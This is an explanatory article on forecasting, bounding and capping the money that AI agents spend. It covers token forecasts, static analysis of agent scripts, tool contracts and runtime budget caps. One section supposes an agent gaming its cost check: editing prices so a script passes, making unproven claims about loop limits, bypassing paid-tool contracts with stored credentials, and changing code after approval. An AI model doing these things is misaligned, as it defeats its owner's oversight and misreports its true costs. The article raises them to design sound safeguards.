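The researchers also asked the agents to forecast their own token use before starting a task. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means that a straight-line fit based on the forecasts explains about 15% of the variation in actual use. For input tokens, which make up most of the bill, the highest correlation was 0.38, for Kimi-K2.

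All eight models also underestimated token use, especially for input tokens. This bias is separate from the weak correlation. If an agent always forecast half the true figure, the correlation would be perfect and its owner could double every forecast. Here the owner could raise the forecasts to the right average, but individual forecasts would still be far off.

The researchers repeated the experiment on two models without the prompt's worked example of an estimate, to test whether the example had caused the low figures. The underestimation became worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

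Forecasting also costs money. GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. Estimates by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task, so an owner would have saved money by running it without an estimate. Correlations improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet, so the 0.39 correlation may not hold for newer models. But even a better forecaster would face the twofold difference between runs of the same task.

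### Asking again midway

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can use what they learn during a task to predict if they will finish within budget. They tested five models in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that need several web searches, software repairs from SWE-bench, and a warehouse simulation with limits on money, time and storage space.

The researchers recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed it up to each turn and asked the same model how much more budget it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Asking during the replay kept the tokens used for forecasting out of the total being forecast.

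For a successful run, a predicted range that contains the actual number of tokens scores higher the narrower it is. If a run needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.7. A range of 500 to 1,500 contains the actual number but scores zero because its width is also 1,000. A range of 1,100 to 1,200 scores zero because it doesn't contain 1,000.

In most settings, fewer than half the ranges contained the true figure. The best result was 50.2%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse setting. All five models gave more ranges that were too low than too high in all four settings. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at forecasting. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges.

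The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would have saved little.

The warehouse simulation always lasts 12 turns, so a run that has spent $200 after four turns would spend $600 in total at the same rate. This kind of extrapolation was often competitive with the models at forecasting money, though the models were usually better at forecasting storage space. It would suit the ticket script, because the number of remaining tickets is known, but it is harder to apply to a coding agent, because the number of remaining turns usually isn't.

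### Stopping early

Even late warnings have some value. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the software stopped each run the first time the model declared it impossible:

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
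| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The last column gives the share of forecasts made during successful runs that wrongly classified the task as impossible. Stopping runs at these false alarms would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings also don't subtract the tokens needed to ask for a forecast on every turn.

Whether it is worth stopping runs that look likely to fail depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 of them fail. A rule that saves half the tokens on failed runs saves $20. If it also stops three runs that would have succeeded, the owner loses three results, which is a good trade if each result is worth $2 and a bad one if each is worth $50.

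Training improved some kinds of forecast more than others. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on Sokoban. Training on examples raised its accuracy in predicting whether a run would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of its ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47%, but only after a second stage of training that rewarded good forecasts. In the warehouse setting, the same model reached 78.5%. Models trained on one setting kept only 17–36% of their score in another, so an owner would probably need to train a forecaster on the kind of work it will forecast.

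### What a forecast can decide

An owner with records of similar runs can often forecast cost without a forecasting model. If the next run is no different in kind from 99 past ones, the chance that it will cost more than all of them is at most 1 in 100. This holds for any distribution of costs. With three past runs, the chance is up to 1 in 4. The records stop being useful when the owner switches the agent to another model, the provider changes its prices, or the tasks become harder.

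Forecasts are most reliable for the total cost of many runs. Suppose a run costs $2 on average, with a standard deviation of $4. For 10,000 independent runs, the total averages $20,000 with a standard deviation of $400. A provider could charge a fixed price of $2.20 per run and almost certainly cover its costs, even though some runs would cost it $20 or more. A customer who pays by use and runs the agent once doesn't benefit from this averaging. The provider's calculation fails if something raises the cost of all runs together, as an outage does for the retry loops.

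A forecast can also help an owner choose between models. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task on average than GPT-5, and the ranking by token use stayed the same on the tasks that every model solved. Comparing the models' costs also requires converting tokens into dollars, since prices differ between models.

For a single run, a rough forecast can trigger a warning. The software might ask the owner for approval whenever the forecast exceeds $5, or suggest a cheaper model. With a correlation of 0.39, such warnings would be better than chance, but many expensive runs would start without one. The models also tend to forecast too low, so even more expensive runs would be missed unless the owner lowered the threshold.

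An owner who can't afford to lose more than $20 on a run still needs a spending cap, even if the forecast chance of exceeding $20 is one in a million.

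## What can be bounded in an agent's script before it runs?

An owner who needs a firm limit on a single run has to start from the code. The ticket script from the first section has a bound in dollars once somebody supplies the sizes and prices that its eight lines leave out. Here is an invented set:

| Call | Highest price | What the price assumes |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_tickets` | $0.01 | One request, at most 200 tickets |
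| `ask_model` | $0.013 | At most 4,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 500 output tokens at $10 per million |
| `send_text` | $0.05 | One text message, charged even if the attempt fails |

The script lists the tickets once. For each ticket, it makes one model call and at most three attempts to send a text, so each ticket takes at most four calls and costs at most $0.013 + 3 × $0.05 = $0.163. For n tickets, the bound is 1 + 4n calls and $0.01 + $0.163n, or 801 calls and $32.61 for 200 tickets.

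On an ordinary day, perhaps 20 of the 200 tickets are urgent and every text goes through on the first try. That run costs $3.61 even if every ticket and answer has the maximum length. The bound is nine times as high, and the $29 difference comes entirely from 580 text messages that the script could send but doesn't.

The bound is still tight, because a run reaches it if the model marks every ticket urgent and the carrier rejects the first two attempts to send each text. This could plausibly happen, since a carrier outage affects every text in the run, and anyone who can submit tickets can word them so that a model is likely to call them urgent.

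The owner can close most of the gap by limiting the number of texts in the code:

```python
texts_left = 60
for ticket in tickets:
    answer = ask_model(PROMPT + ticket.text)
    if answer.urgent:
        for attempt in range(min(3, texts_left)):
            texts_left -= 1
            if send_text(ON_CALL, answer.summary):
                break
```

The bound falls to $0.01 + $2.60 + 60 × $0.05 = $5.61. But on a day with 70 urgent tickets, the engineer would hear about at most 60. The owner has to decide whether lowering the worst case by $27 is worth the risk of missing urgent tickets.

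The original script also has a minimum of 201 calls for 200 tickets, because it asks the model about each one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves minimums for a formal model of the software around a language model. It counts the software's calls to the language model and, separately, the pieces of input the software exposes outside those calls. If the minimum for a task exceeds the budget, rewriting the script won't bring it within budget.

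### What each assumption is worth

The figure of $32.61 depends on several facts that the original script does not enforce. Removing them one at a time shows how much of the bound each one supports:

| Assumption removed | What the analyser must allow instead | Bound for 200 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $32.61 |
| The client library never retries | Three requests for every call | $97.83 |
| Answers have at most 500 tokens | 100,000 tokens, the model's own maximum | $231.61 |
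| The prompt and ticket have at most 4,000 tokens | 1 million tokens, the most the model accepts | $431.01 |
| `fetch_tickets` returns at most 200 tickets | Any number | None |

The library's retries are the easiest to overlook because they don't appear in the script. The provider may charge for every attempt, and retries at different levels multiply. If the script tries three times and the library makes up to three requests each time, one urgent ticket can cause up to nine text messages.

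Without an output limit, one answer of 100,000 tokens costs $1. The limit must also cover any hidden reasoning text that the provider bills as output. A long answer can also raise the carrier's bill, since carriers commonly charge for a long text as several messages. If a summary filled ten messages, each attempt would cost $0.50 and the bound would rise to $302.61.

A customer can make a ticket very long by pasting in a log file, and the original script sends the whole text to the model. Cutting the text to a fixed number of characters is simple, but providers bill by token. Many tokenizers never produce more tokens than the text has bytes, so with those, cutting the text at 3,500 bytes keeps it within 3,500 tokens. This discards far more text than necessary, though, because English averages several characters per token. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer avoids the problem.

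If `fetch_tickets` ignores its limit, as two of Yelp's functions once did, the formula still holds but n has no upper bound. With 10,000 tickets the script could cost $1,630.01. Looping over `tickets[:200]` instead of `tickets` caps n at 200 in the script itself, so the analyser can bound n without relying on the service.

When several assumptions fail at once, the bound is higher than one would expect from the separate figures. With retries, unlimited answers and uncut tickets together, each ticket can cost 3 × ($2 + $1 + $0.15) = $9.45, and the bound is $1,890.03.

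### What defeats analysis of ordinary Python

The ticket script is easy to bound because all its paid calls are visible and its loops go through a list or a fixed range. These lines are all valid Python, and an analyser can't bound any of them from the script alone:

```python
exec(answer.code)                      # runs code that a model wrote
subprocess.run(["python", "job.py"])   # starts another program
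for event in service.events():         # may never end
    handle(event)
report = research(topic)               # calls models inside
```

The code in `answer.code` does not exist until the script runs, so it can't be analysed beforehand, and it could contain any loop. A subprocess may run a program that already exists, but the analyser would have to bound that program too. The program may be in another language, or the script may download it during the run.

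The loop over `service.events()` may never end, even though it looks like a loop over a list, because a Python `for` loop also accepts an iterator, which can produce items on demand without end. A single call to `research` might start an agent that makes 50 model calls.

A script that chooses a tool by name, for example with `getattr(tools, answer.tool_name)`, poses a milder problem. If the set of tools is fixed and each has a maximum price, the analyser can assume the script picks the most expensive one, which gives a sound but loose bound.

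### Loops without a limit in real projects

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched published agent projects for loops that can keep making model or tool calls without an effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads Python code that uses any of eight agent frameworks, such as LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. These frameworks are libraries that run the cycle of model and tool calls for the programmer.

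IAL-Scan records the loops, model calls, tool calls, limits and growing message lists in the code. It then adds the connections that the framework makes implicitly, such as when a developer registers a tool in one file and the framework runs it later. It searches the resulting graph for cycles that repeat costly work. For each cycle, it identifies what controls whether the cycle continues and checks whether a limit covers all of it.

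A loop has no fixed limit if its only exit depends on the model's reply. In the project bisheng, a loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and the code sets no other limit. Each pass adds the reply and the tool's result to the message history, so the input to the next model call is longer.

The position of a limit also matters. A developer may limit an inner agent to 10 turns but put it inside a loop that restarts the agent whenever an evaluator rejects its work. The inner limit does not cap the number of restarts. If the outer loop stops after five passes, the two limits together allow at most 50 turns.

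Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model removed those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between several agents (14). In LiteRAG, for example, a planner keeps calling a model until it returns a plan in the right format.

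The confirmed loops affect fewer than 1% of the projects, but this is a minimum because IAL-Scan deliberately skips some loops that can also cost money, such as those that page through search results. Without the language model's filter, 272 of the 340 reports would have been false alarms, so a gate that rejected every candidate would block many harmless programs. A coding agent using the same model without the analysis found 50 of the 68 loops and used about 34 times as many tokens per project.

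IAL-Scan finds missing limits but does not calculate a cost. When it can't determine which function a call will reach, it marks the target as unresolved. That is reasonable for a bug finder, but an analysis that bounds spending has to either account for the call or report the bound as "unknown".

### Languages an agent could write instead

Since the agent writes the script, the agent's owner can require it to use a language that is easier to analyse. *λ-Tool*, a small open-source project, does this for scripts that call several tools. The model writes in a typed language instead of Python, and a type checker examines the script before it runs. According to the project's own description, the language rules out infinite loops, missing fields, unhandled exceptions and accidental double writes by construction.

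Guaranteeing that every loop ends does not limit spending, because a loop can make a million paid calls before it ends. To bound the cost in dollars, the language would also need a maximum length for every list and a price for every tool.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a typed language in which scripts can start agents. Each agent call specifies the type of result it must return and how deeply agents may start further agents. The paper treats an agent call as a language model writing another program, which then runs. It proves that the type system's guarantees for ordinary programs also hold for programs that call agents, whatever program the language model writes within the depth limit.

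A depth limit alone doesn't limit cost. If every agent starts five others and the depth is three, the script can start 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents. If every agent starts 50, the total is 127,550. An owner also needs to limit how many agents each program may start.

Such restrictions rule out some useful code. For example, a script can't follow "next page" links until they run out unless it sets a maximum number of pages. Programmers who write for the Linux verifier find such rules tiresome, but an agent can read the rejection and try again within seconds. At the prices above, a rewrite of 2,000 output tokens costs 2 cents, plus the price of reading the old version. The number of rewrites needs a limit too, because an agent that keeps failing the check keeps spending money.

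### Contracts for tools

A tool's price and output size are usually not in the script that calls it. A tool contract would state them in a form an analyser can read:

```
fetch_tickets(limit)   at most $0.01
                       returns at most `limit` tickets of 3,500 tokens
ask_model(text)        at most $2 per million tokens of text + $0.005
                       returns at most 500 tokens
send_text(to, text)    at most $0.05
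                       sends one message, cutting off longer text
research(topic)        at most $2.00
                       returns at most 2,500 tokens
```

The output sizes matter because one tool's output is often another tool's input. The prompt is 500 tokens and each ticket is at most 3,500, so the analyser can derive the limit of 4,000 input tokens and then the maximum price of $0.013 per model call. If the contract for `fetch_tickets` allowed 7,500 tokens per ticket, that maximum would rise to $0.021 even if the model's own contract stayed the same.

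Contracts also let an analyser bound a script that uses `research` without examining the agent inside it. At no more than $2 per call, researching ten topics costs at most $20. Whoever provides `research` must ensure that limit holds, either by bounding its code or by enforcing a cap inside the tool. Nomos, the contract language described in the section on amortized analysis, divides the work in the same way.

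The contract should also account for failures. A script may catch an error from a cheap model and send the same request to one that costs $0.05, so each call could cost $0.063 in total. Chu and colleagues attach credit to exceptions, and that credit can pay for the second request. The amount can depend on the data the exception carries, so an error that returns 30 unprocessed items can carry enough credit to process them. An agent's language would need its own version of these rules.

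Like any annotation, a contract can be wrong. The software that runs the tools can enforce the size limits by cutting outputs that are too long, much as Kubernetes refuses objects larger than their declared size. It can't enforce a price after the provider has charged it, so the price has to come from terms the provider has committed to, or from limits set in the request, such as a maximum number of output tokens.

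### Recomputing the bound as sizes become known

A bound for 200 tickets is much too high on a day when there are only 37. The listing call costs a cent and returns the actual number, so the software can pause the script after that call and put n = 37 into the formula. The remaining work costs at most 37 × $0.163 = $6.03. This is a staged analysis, in which the formula comes from the code before the run and the software fills in sizes during the run.

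The script can be rearranged to make later stages more informative. Suppose it first asks the model about all the tickets and only then sends the texts:

| Point in the run | What the software has learned | Bound on the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | At most 200 tickets | $32.61 |
| After the listing call | 37 tickets | $6.04 |
| After the model calls | 4 of them are urgent | $1.09 |

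By the last stage, only the four urgent tickets can trigger text messages, so the texts cost at most 4 × $0.15 = $0.60. The model calls cost at most $2.61 even with 200 tickets, so an owner could let the script run through them without approval and ask to see the final figure before any text goes out.

With the new order, the engineer hears about the first urgent ticket only after the model has read the last one. For an alert, this delay might matter more than the money.

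The recalculated figure also holds only if the list doesn't change. If the script or another program can add tickets after the count, the loop may make more than 37 passes. Looping over a copy that can't change removes this risk.

### When the model chooses the next step

In an agent loop, the code no longer determines which tools run or in what order. Its program can be short:

```python
context = TASK
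for step in range(20):
    action = ask_model(context)
    if action.done:
        break
    result = run_tool(action)
    context += action.text + result
```

The number of calls is still easy to bound, at 20 model calls and 20 tool calls. But each model call rereads the whole conversation, which is the main reason the coding agents in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* used more than 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

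If the context starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by at most 3,000 a step, the model reads at most 2,000 tokens in the first step, 5,000 in the second and 59,000 in the twentieth. For S steps, the total is at most

2,000·S + 3,000·S(S − 1)/2.

For 20 steps, this gives 40,000 + 570,000 = 610,000 tokens, or $1.22 at $2 per million. Multiplying the number of steps by the largest context gives 20 × 59,000 = 1,180,000 tokens, almost twice as many. This is the same kind of overestimate an analyser made by multiplying the two loops over pairs of documents.

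Because the formula is quadratic, doubling the step limit from 20 to 40 raises the bound on an agent's input about fourfold, to 2,420,000 tokens.

The growth per step depends on the limits on the model's answer (here 500 tokens) and the tool's result (here 2,500). If a tool without such a limit returns 100,000 tokens in the first step, the model reads them in each of the 19 later steps, which costs $3.80. The same result in the nineteenth step costs $0.20, because the model reads it once.

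Caching makes a normal run cost far less than the bound. If every repeated token costs a tenth of the normal price, the 610,000 tokens cost about $0.23. A sound bound can't include this discount unless the provider guarantees it, because cached text can expire while the agent waits for a slow tool.

The choice of tools adds another gap between the bound and the actual cost. With 20 steps and text messages as the most expensive tool, a run costs at most $2.32, including up to $1 for tools and $0.10 for the model's answers. Adding the $2 `research` tool raises the bound to $41.32, even if the agent never uses it, because the bound has to cover the case where the model chooses it in every step. If the loop allows at most three uses of `research`, the bound drops to $8.17.

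Some agents have a tool that runs Python scripts they write. No contract can give that tool a fixed price unless something else limits what a script may spend. The software could instead analyse each script when the agent submits it and run it only if its bound fits the remaining budget. Each script would be a fixed program when analysed, even though the agent loop as a whole is not.

### Why a step limit can fail

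An agent loop costs at most its number of steps times the most that one step can cost. In the loop above, each step can make a model call and a tool call. If each call costs at most 1 cent, 20 steps cost at most 40 cents. Multiplying the number of steps by the price of the most expensive call would give 20 cents, which is too low because it counts only one call per step.

The rule has a more serious flaw when the program uses recursion. This function asks a model to improve a text, then applies the rest of the procedure twice:

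```python
def improve(steps, text):
    if steps == 0:
        return text
    draft = ask_model(text)
    return improve(steps - 1, improve(steps - 1, draft))
```

A programmer might write a function that calls itself once to revise a draft and again to revise the revision. The step limit falls by one at each level of recursion, so the function always ends. But each call starts two more until the limit runs out, so a limit of n leads to 2ⁿ − 1 model calls. With a limit of three, the function makes seven model calls. With a limit of 20, it makes 1,048,575, which at a cent each cost $10,485.75 instead of the 20 cents that 20 calls would cost.

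An ordinary type checker accepts the function because it takes a text and returns a text, and the function can also be proved to end. The rule is valid only if each step continues the loop at most once, so a language that relies on the rule has to enforce this condition. Some type systems can do so by letting a program use a value at most once. *Token Budgets* applies such types to budgets in Rust. Chu and colleagues similarly restrict effect handlers to resuming an interrupted program only once, so that no waiting part of it runs twice.

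Another remedy is to have all the calls share one counter. If `improve` lowered it before every model call and stopped at zero, a limit of 20 would again allow at most 20 model calls. Amortized analysis can also bound the original function correctly. Kahn and Hoffmann's exponential credit, p·(2ⁿ − 1), equals the function's cost when p is the price of one model call.

The step limit can also be hard to find. Developers often define part of an agent in a configuration file and the rest in Python, so a checker has to read both to assess the loop. If it reads only the configuration file, it will report a missing limit even if the code sets one, and it will accept a limit that the code later overrides.

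### Costs that outlive the script

Some calls start a charge that continues after the script ends. A script might rent a server at $3 an hour, use it for 40 seconds and exit without shutting it down. The server costs about 3 cents while the script runs. If nobody notices it for 30 days, it costs $2,160.

```python
server = start_server("large")   # $3 an hour
run_job(server)
server.stop()
```

If `run_job` raises an exception, the last line never runs. Placing it in a `finally` block, which Python executes even after an exception, solves that case. But the block won't run if the sandbox reaches its timeout and the provider ends the program at once, so a timeout meant to save money can leave the server running.

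When a tool such as `start_server` commits the script to future spending, its contract has to count the full amount at the time of the call. If `start_server` requires a maximum lifetime of eight hours, after which the provider shuts the server down, the analyser can count $24. If the tool has no maximum lifetime, the analyser should report that the script's cost has no bound.

A scheduled job keeps costing money for as long as its schedule exists, so the analyser needs an end date to calculate a total. For example, an hourly model call at $0.013 per call costs $9.36 every 30 days. Stored files, subscriptions and agents that continue in the background also need end dates, although a few stored files may cost so little that the owner prefers to ignore them.

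### What a reviewer gains from a stated bound

A person who approves an agent's script can compare $32.61 with the budget without reading every line. The formula is often more useful than the total. For the ticket script, the formula shows that text messages account for $30 of the $32.61, so limiting the number of texts would reduce the total far more than shortening the prompt.

A bound can also expose a mistake in the script. If the agent was supposed to check 200 tickets and the analyser reports a bound of 40,000 model calls, the script probably has a loop inside a loop. When the agent revises a script, the reviewer can compare the old and new formulas and see, for example, that the price per ticket has risen from $0.163 to $0.50. A result of "unknown" is also useful if the analyser identifies the line that caused it, because the reviewer can ask the agent to add a limit there.

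The reviewer has to see the assumptions next to the number. A report might read "at most $32.61, provided that `fetch_tickets` returns at most 200 tickets and the library doesn't retry". Someone who has used the library can then object to a wrong assumption before the script runs. A bound can be correct even if the script doesn't do its job, for example if it sends 600 pointless messages.

### Why the agent must not control the analyser or the prices

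An agent that can edit the price list can make any script look cheap, even without intending to deceive anyone. If it is told to produce a script that passes a $10 check, changing the price of a text message from $0.05 to $0.01 is easier than redesigning the script. The reported bound for 200 tickets would fall to $8.61, but the carrier would still charge $0.05 per message.

Annotations have the same weakness. A comment that a loop runs at most ten times is only the agent's claim, and the analyser should not accept it without proof. The agent can instead write the limit into the code, which enforces it during the run, or supply a certificate for a small independent checker, like those described for loops. In both cases the agent finds the bound without having to be trusted.

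The owner should therefore keep the analyser, the tool contracts and the prices where the agent can read but not change them. Reading them lets the agent design a cheaper script. The owner also has to stop the script from bypassing the contracts for paid tools. A Python script can replace `ask_model` with another function of the same name, or call the service directly with a password stored in the sandbox, and the contract would cover neither call.

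The approved script must also be the one that runs. The software can store a fingerprint of the code and the libraries it imports, and block the script from running if either has changed since the analysis. Without this check, an agent could fix a small bug after approval and add a retry loop that the reviewer never saw.

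## What must a runtime cap add, and where do such caps fail?

A script can cost more than its approved bound if an assumption behind the bound is wrong, for example because the carrier has raised its prices. The bound for an agent loop with many tools may also be too high to be useful. In both cases the owner needs a cap that limits spending while the script runs, but nobody knows the exact price of a model call until the model finishes its answer.

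### Reserve, send, settle

A reliable cap reserves money before each paid call. The software works out the most the call could cost, adds this to the money already spent and the money reserved for calls still in progress, and refuses the call if the total exceeds the cap. Otherwise it reserves the amount and sends the request. When the actual charge arrives, the software replaces the reservation with that charge.

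```python
def paid_call(request):
    most = highest_price(request)
    with lock:
        if budget.spent + budget.reserved + most > budget.cap:
            raise BudgetExceeded
        budget.reserved += most
    charge = send(request)       # if this fails, the reservation stays
    with lock:
        budget.reserved -= most
        budget.spent += charge
```

The lock allows only one part of the program at a time to read or change the budget. Suppose the cap is $5, the script has spent $4.20, and $0.50 is reserved for a call in progress. A new request that could cost $0.40 would bring the total to $5.10, so the software refuses it. If that call then settles at $0.20, the script has spent $4.40, and the same request fits under the cap.

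If no call costs more than its reservation, the total of spent and reserved money never exceeds the cap. This is because the software checks that total before every reservation, and settling a call can only lower it.

The provider may still charge for a request that times out, so its reservation has to stay. In the example above, if the call in progress timed out, $0.30 would be left for the rest of the run.

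OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) implements a working runtime cap in Python. In its example, a support ticket has a budget of $0.02, at invented prices. The controller prices the request's 1,200 input tokens at the highest input rate, $8 per million, adds the maximum output of 250 tokens at $20 per million, and reserves the total, $0.0146. The reply costs $0.01, which leaves $0.01. A second reply could also cost $0.0146, so the controller refuses the second request.

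OpenAI's controller also requires the programmer to turn off automatic retries, because they could cost money that nobody reserved. If a charge remains unknown, the controller keeps the reservation and stops the run permanently. This is stricter than the code above, which would let other calls use the remaining money.

### Sixty-three reports of overspending

*Token Budgets*, a June 2026 paper by independent researcher Sajjad Khan, collects public reports of agents overspending. Khan searched the GitHub issue trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to 2026, Khan kept 110 and counted 63 of them as confirmed overruns. The rest were gaps that project maintainers had acknowledged (28), requests for budget features (14) and borderline cases (5).

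One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another lost $235 in four days when a fault caused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get stuck in a loop while compressing its conversation history. Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 reports. In 11 reports, an agent had handed work to several others.

A second person labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels, and the two agreed on 101 of 113 labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.837. These labels recorded whether a report was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. Khan separately divided the cases into 63 confirmed overruns and 47 others, so the agreement doesn't directly test the figure of 63. Agreement on the causes was weaker, with a kappa of 0.44.

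The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for their reports of cost problems and had no count of the runs that went well. *Token Budgets* includes a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without cost-related search terms. Twelve of them had similar reports, which suggests that the problem is not limited to a few projects. But only one person classified this sample, and it doesn't give a rate of overspending per run either.

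### Two sub-agents and one balance

Checking the balance before each call isn't enough when several agents share a budget. Suppose two sub-agents share a cap of $5, of which the script has already spent $4.20:

| Step | What happens | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads the balance and sees $0.80 left | $4.20 |
| 2 | Agent B reads the balance and sees $0.80 left | $4.20 |
| 3 | Agent A makes a call that costs $0.50 | $4.70 |
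| 4 | Agent B makes a call that costs $0.50 | $5.20 |

Each agent followed the rule, but together they exceeded the cap. The record may also be too low. If each agent adds its own $0.50 to the $4.20 it read and saves the result, the record shows $4.70, and a third agent would calculate that it had $0.30 left.

Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which part of the program runs first. It happens easily with agents because a model call can take several seconds, during which other agents can read the old balance. A lock around both the check and the reservation prevents it. With the lock, agent A reserves $0.50, which brings the total to $4.70, and the software then rejects agent B's request.

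In *Token Budgets*, Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that called a small Claude model at the same time. Each call needed a reservation of 31 thousandths of a cent and actually cost 23 thousandths, except in the Rust version with a shared budget, where Khan used a much shorter prompt that cost 1 thousandth. Khan ran each version 30 times:

| Version | Cap (thousandths of a cent) | Calls allowed | Runs over the cap |
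|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three calls went through and cost 69 thousandths of a cent. Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 runs show how the race works but don't measure how often it would happen in practice. The version without a lock stayed within the cap whenever the cap was large enough for all three calls.

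Splitting the budget among sub-agents also prevents the race, but it can leave usable money unspent. With a cap of 60, each sub-agent had 20 and needed 31 to make a call, so none could proceed, although the full budget would have covered one call.

### What types can guarantee

In Khan's Rust versions with a split budget, a program can use each budget value only once. Spending from a budget returns a new, smaller one, and splitting it returns two. The Rust compiler rejects any program that copies a budget, spends from the same one twice, or uses it after splitting it. For *Token Budgets*, Khan wrote nine short programs that broke these rules, and the compiler rejected all nine.

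The types protect only the bookkeeping. The program enforces the cap with a subtraction before each call, which works only if the highest price is correct. Khan found that a four-line Python counter using the same prices worked just as well for a single agent, with none of 30 runs exceeding the cap. The types help most when several agents share a budget and a programmer might forget the lock.

Most of the projects in Khan's catalogue use Python, which has no such types. Even in Rust, the guarantee covers only one running program. Code that calls the provider directly bypasses the budget. Copies of an agent on different machines need a shared record that checks the budget and reserves money in a single operation.

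### The price of caution

A reservation has to cover the most a call could cost, which is usually far more than it does cost. Khan reports in *Token Budgets* that the default method reserves four to six times the real cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average reservation was 6.2 times the real cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls had very large reservations relative to their cost. An owner who runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would need up to $3,000 available to spend $500.

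The excess reservation matters most when agents work in parallel. Suppose each call costs $0.10 but needs a reservation of $0.60. Under a $5 cap, only eight calls can run at once, because a ninth would bring the reservations to $5.40, even though all nine would cost only $0.90. If the calls run one after another, the software returns the excess after each call, so the script can make 45 of the 50 calls that the budget could pay for.

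Khan also tested the method in Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents, with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The software completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused. Without a cap, the tasks would have cost about 7.3 cents.

Better estimates reduce the waste. Asking the provider to count the tokens before each call brings the reservation close to the real cost, but in Khan's tests this added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. A method that adjusts its estimates as it goes reserved a median of 2.1 times the real cost with no delay.

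It is hard to reserve the right amount of money for the hidden reasoning text that some models produce. *Token Budgets* puts this text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and warns that the output limit in a request may not cover it. For example, a script that limits answers to 500 tokens at $10 per million tokens might reserve half a cent, but the call would cost 25.5 cents if the model also produced 25,000 hidden tokens. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens as part of the output total, and its controller stops the run if that total exceeds the limit. The script's owner therefore has to check whether the limit applies to hidden text for each provider and model. Some providers have a separate setting that limits reasoning.

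The last step, settling, depends on the provider reporting the right charge. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a 2-cent cap and a provider that reported only half of the real cost, and the real cost exceeded the cap in 666 of them. When the provider reported only a fifth of the real cost, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Checking the real bill after every three calls lowered the average overshoot to 23%. An owner can avoid relying on these reports by never returning unused reservations, but then the script stops much earlier.

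### Where a cap can sit

The caps described so far run inside the agent's own program, where they can block individual calls. But they cover only the costs the programmer included. OpenAI's controller, for example, leaves out hosted tools such as web search, as well as storage and streamed answers.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) extends the cap to several resources and several agents. A contract sets the agent's inputs and outputs, the tools it may use, a time limit and a test for success. It also limits each resource, for instance to 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and $5. When an agent hands work to other agents, their combined budgets can't exceed its own. If an agent with $5 gives $2 each to two helpers, it has $1 left.

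The monitoring software tracks whichever limit is closest to being reached. If an agent has spent $1 of $5 but made 45 of its 50 calls, the software treats the contract as 90% used and can warn the agent to finish. Ye and Tan point out that stating the budget in the prompt is not enough, because models often exceed tight limits given only that way. A programmer also has to decide how to handle an agent that has made exactly 50 of 50 calls, because Ye and Tan's definitions treat this both as permitted and as a violation.

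Ye and Tan report that contracts cut token use by 90% in a task that agents repeated in rounds. In a separate test with a 2-cent cap, *Token Budgets* found no difference between Agent Contracts, the Rust budget and a Python counter with a lock. All three allowed one call and refused the second.

A gateway is a server between the agents and the model providers, so it can apply one cap to programs in any language. *Agent Iteration Budgets*, from the documentation of the widely used gateway LiteLLM, describes a cap for each session. The gateway adds the cost of a call after the call succeeds and checks the total before the next one. In the documentation's sample error message, a session with a $5.00 limit has spent $5.0032. The overshoot can be much larger if an agent makes several calls at once. If a session has spent $4.90 and ten $0.50 calls arrive before any of them finishes, all ten can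 pass the check, and the session ends at $9.90.

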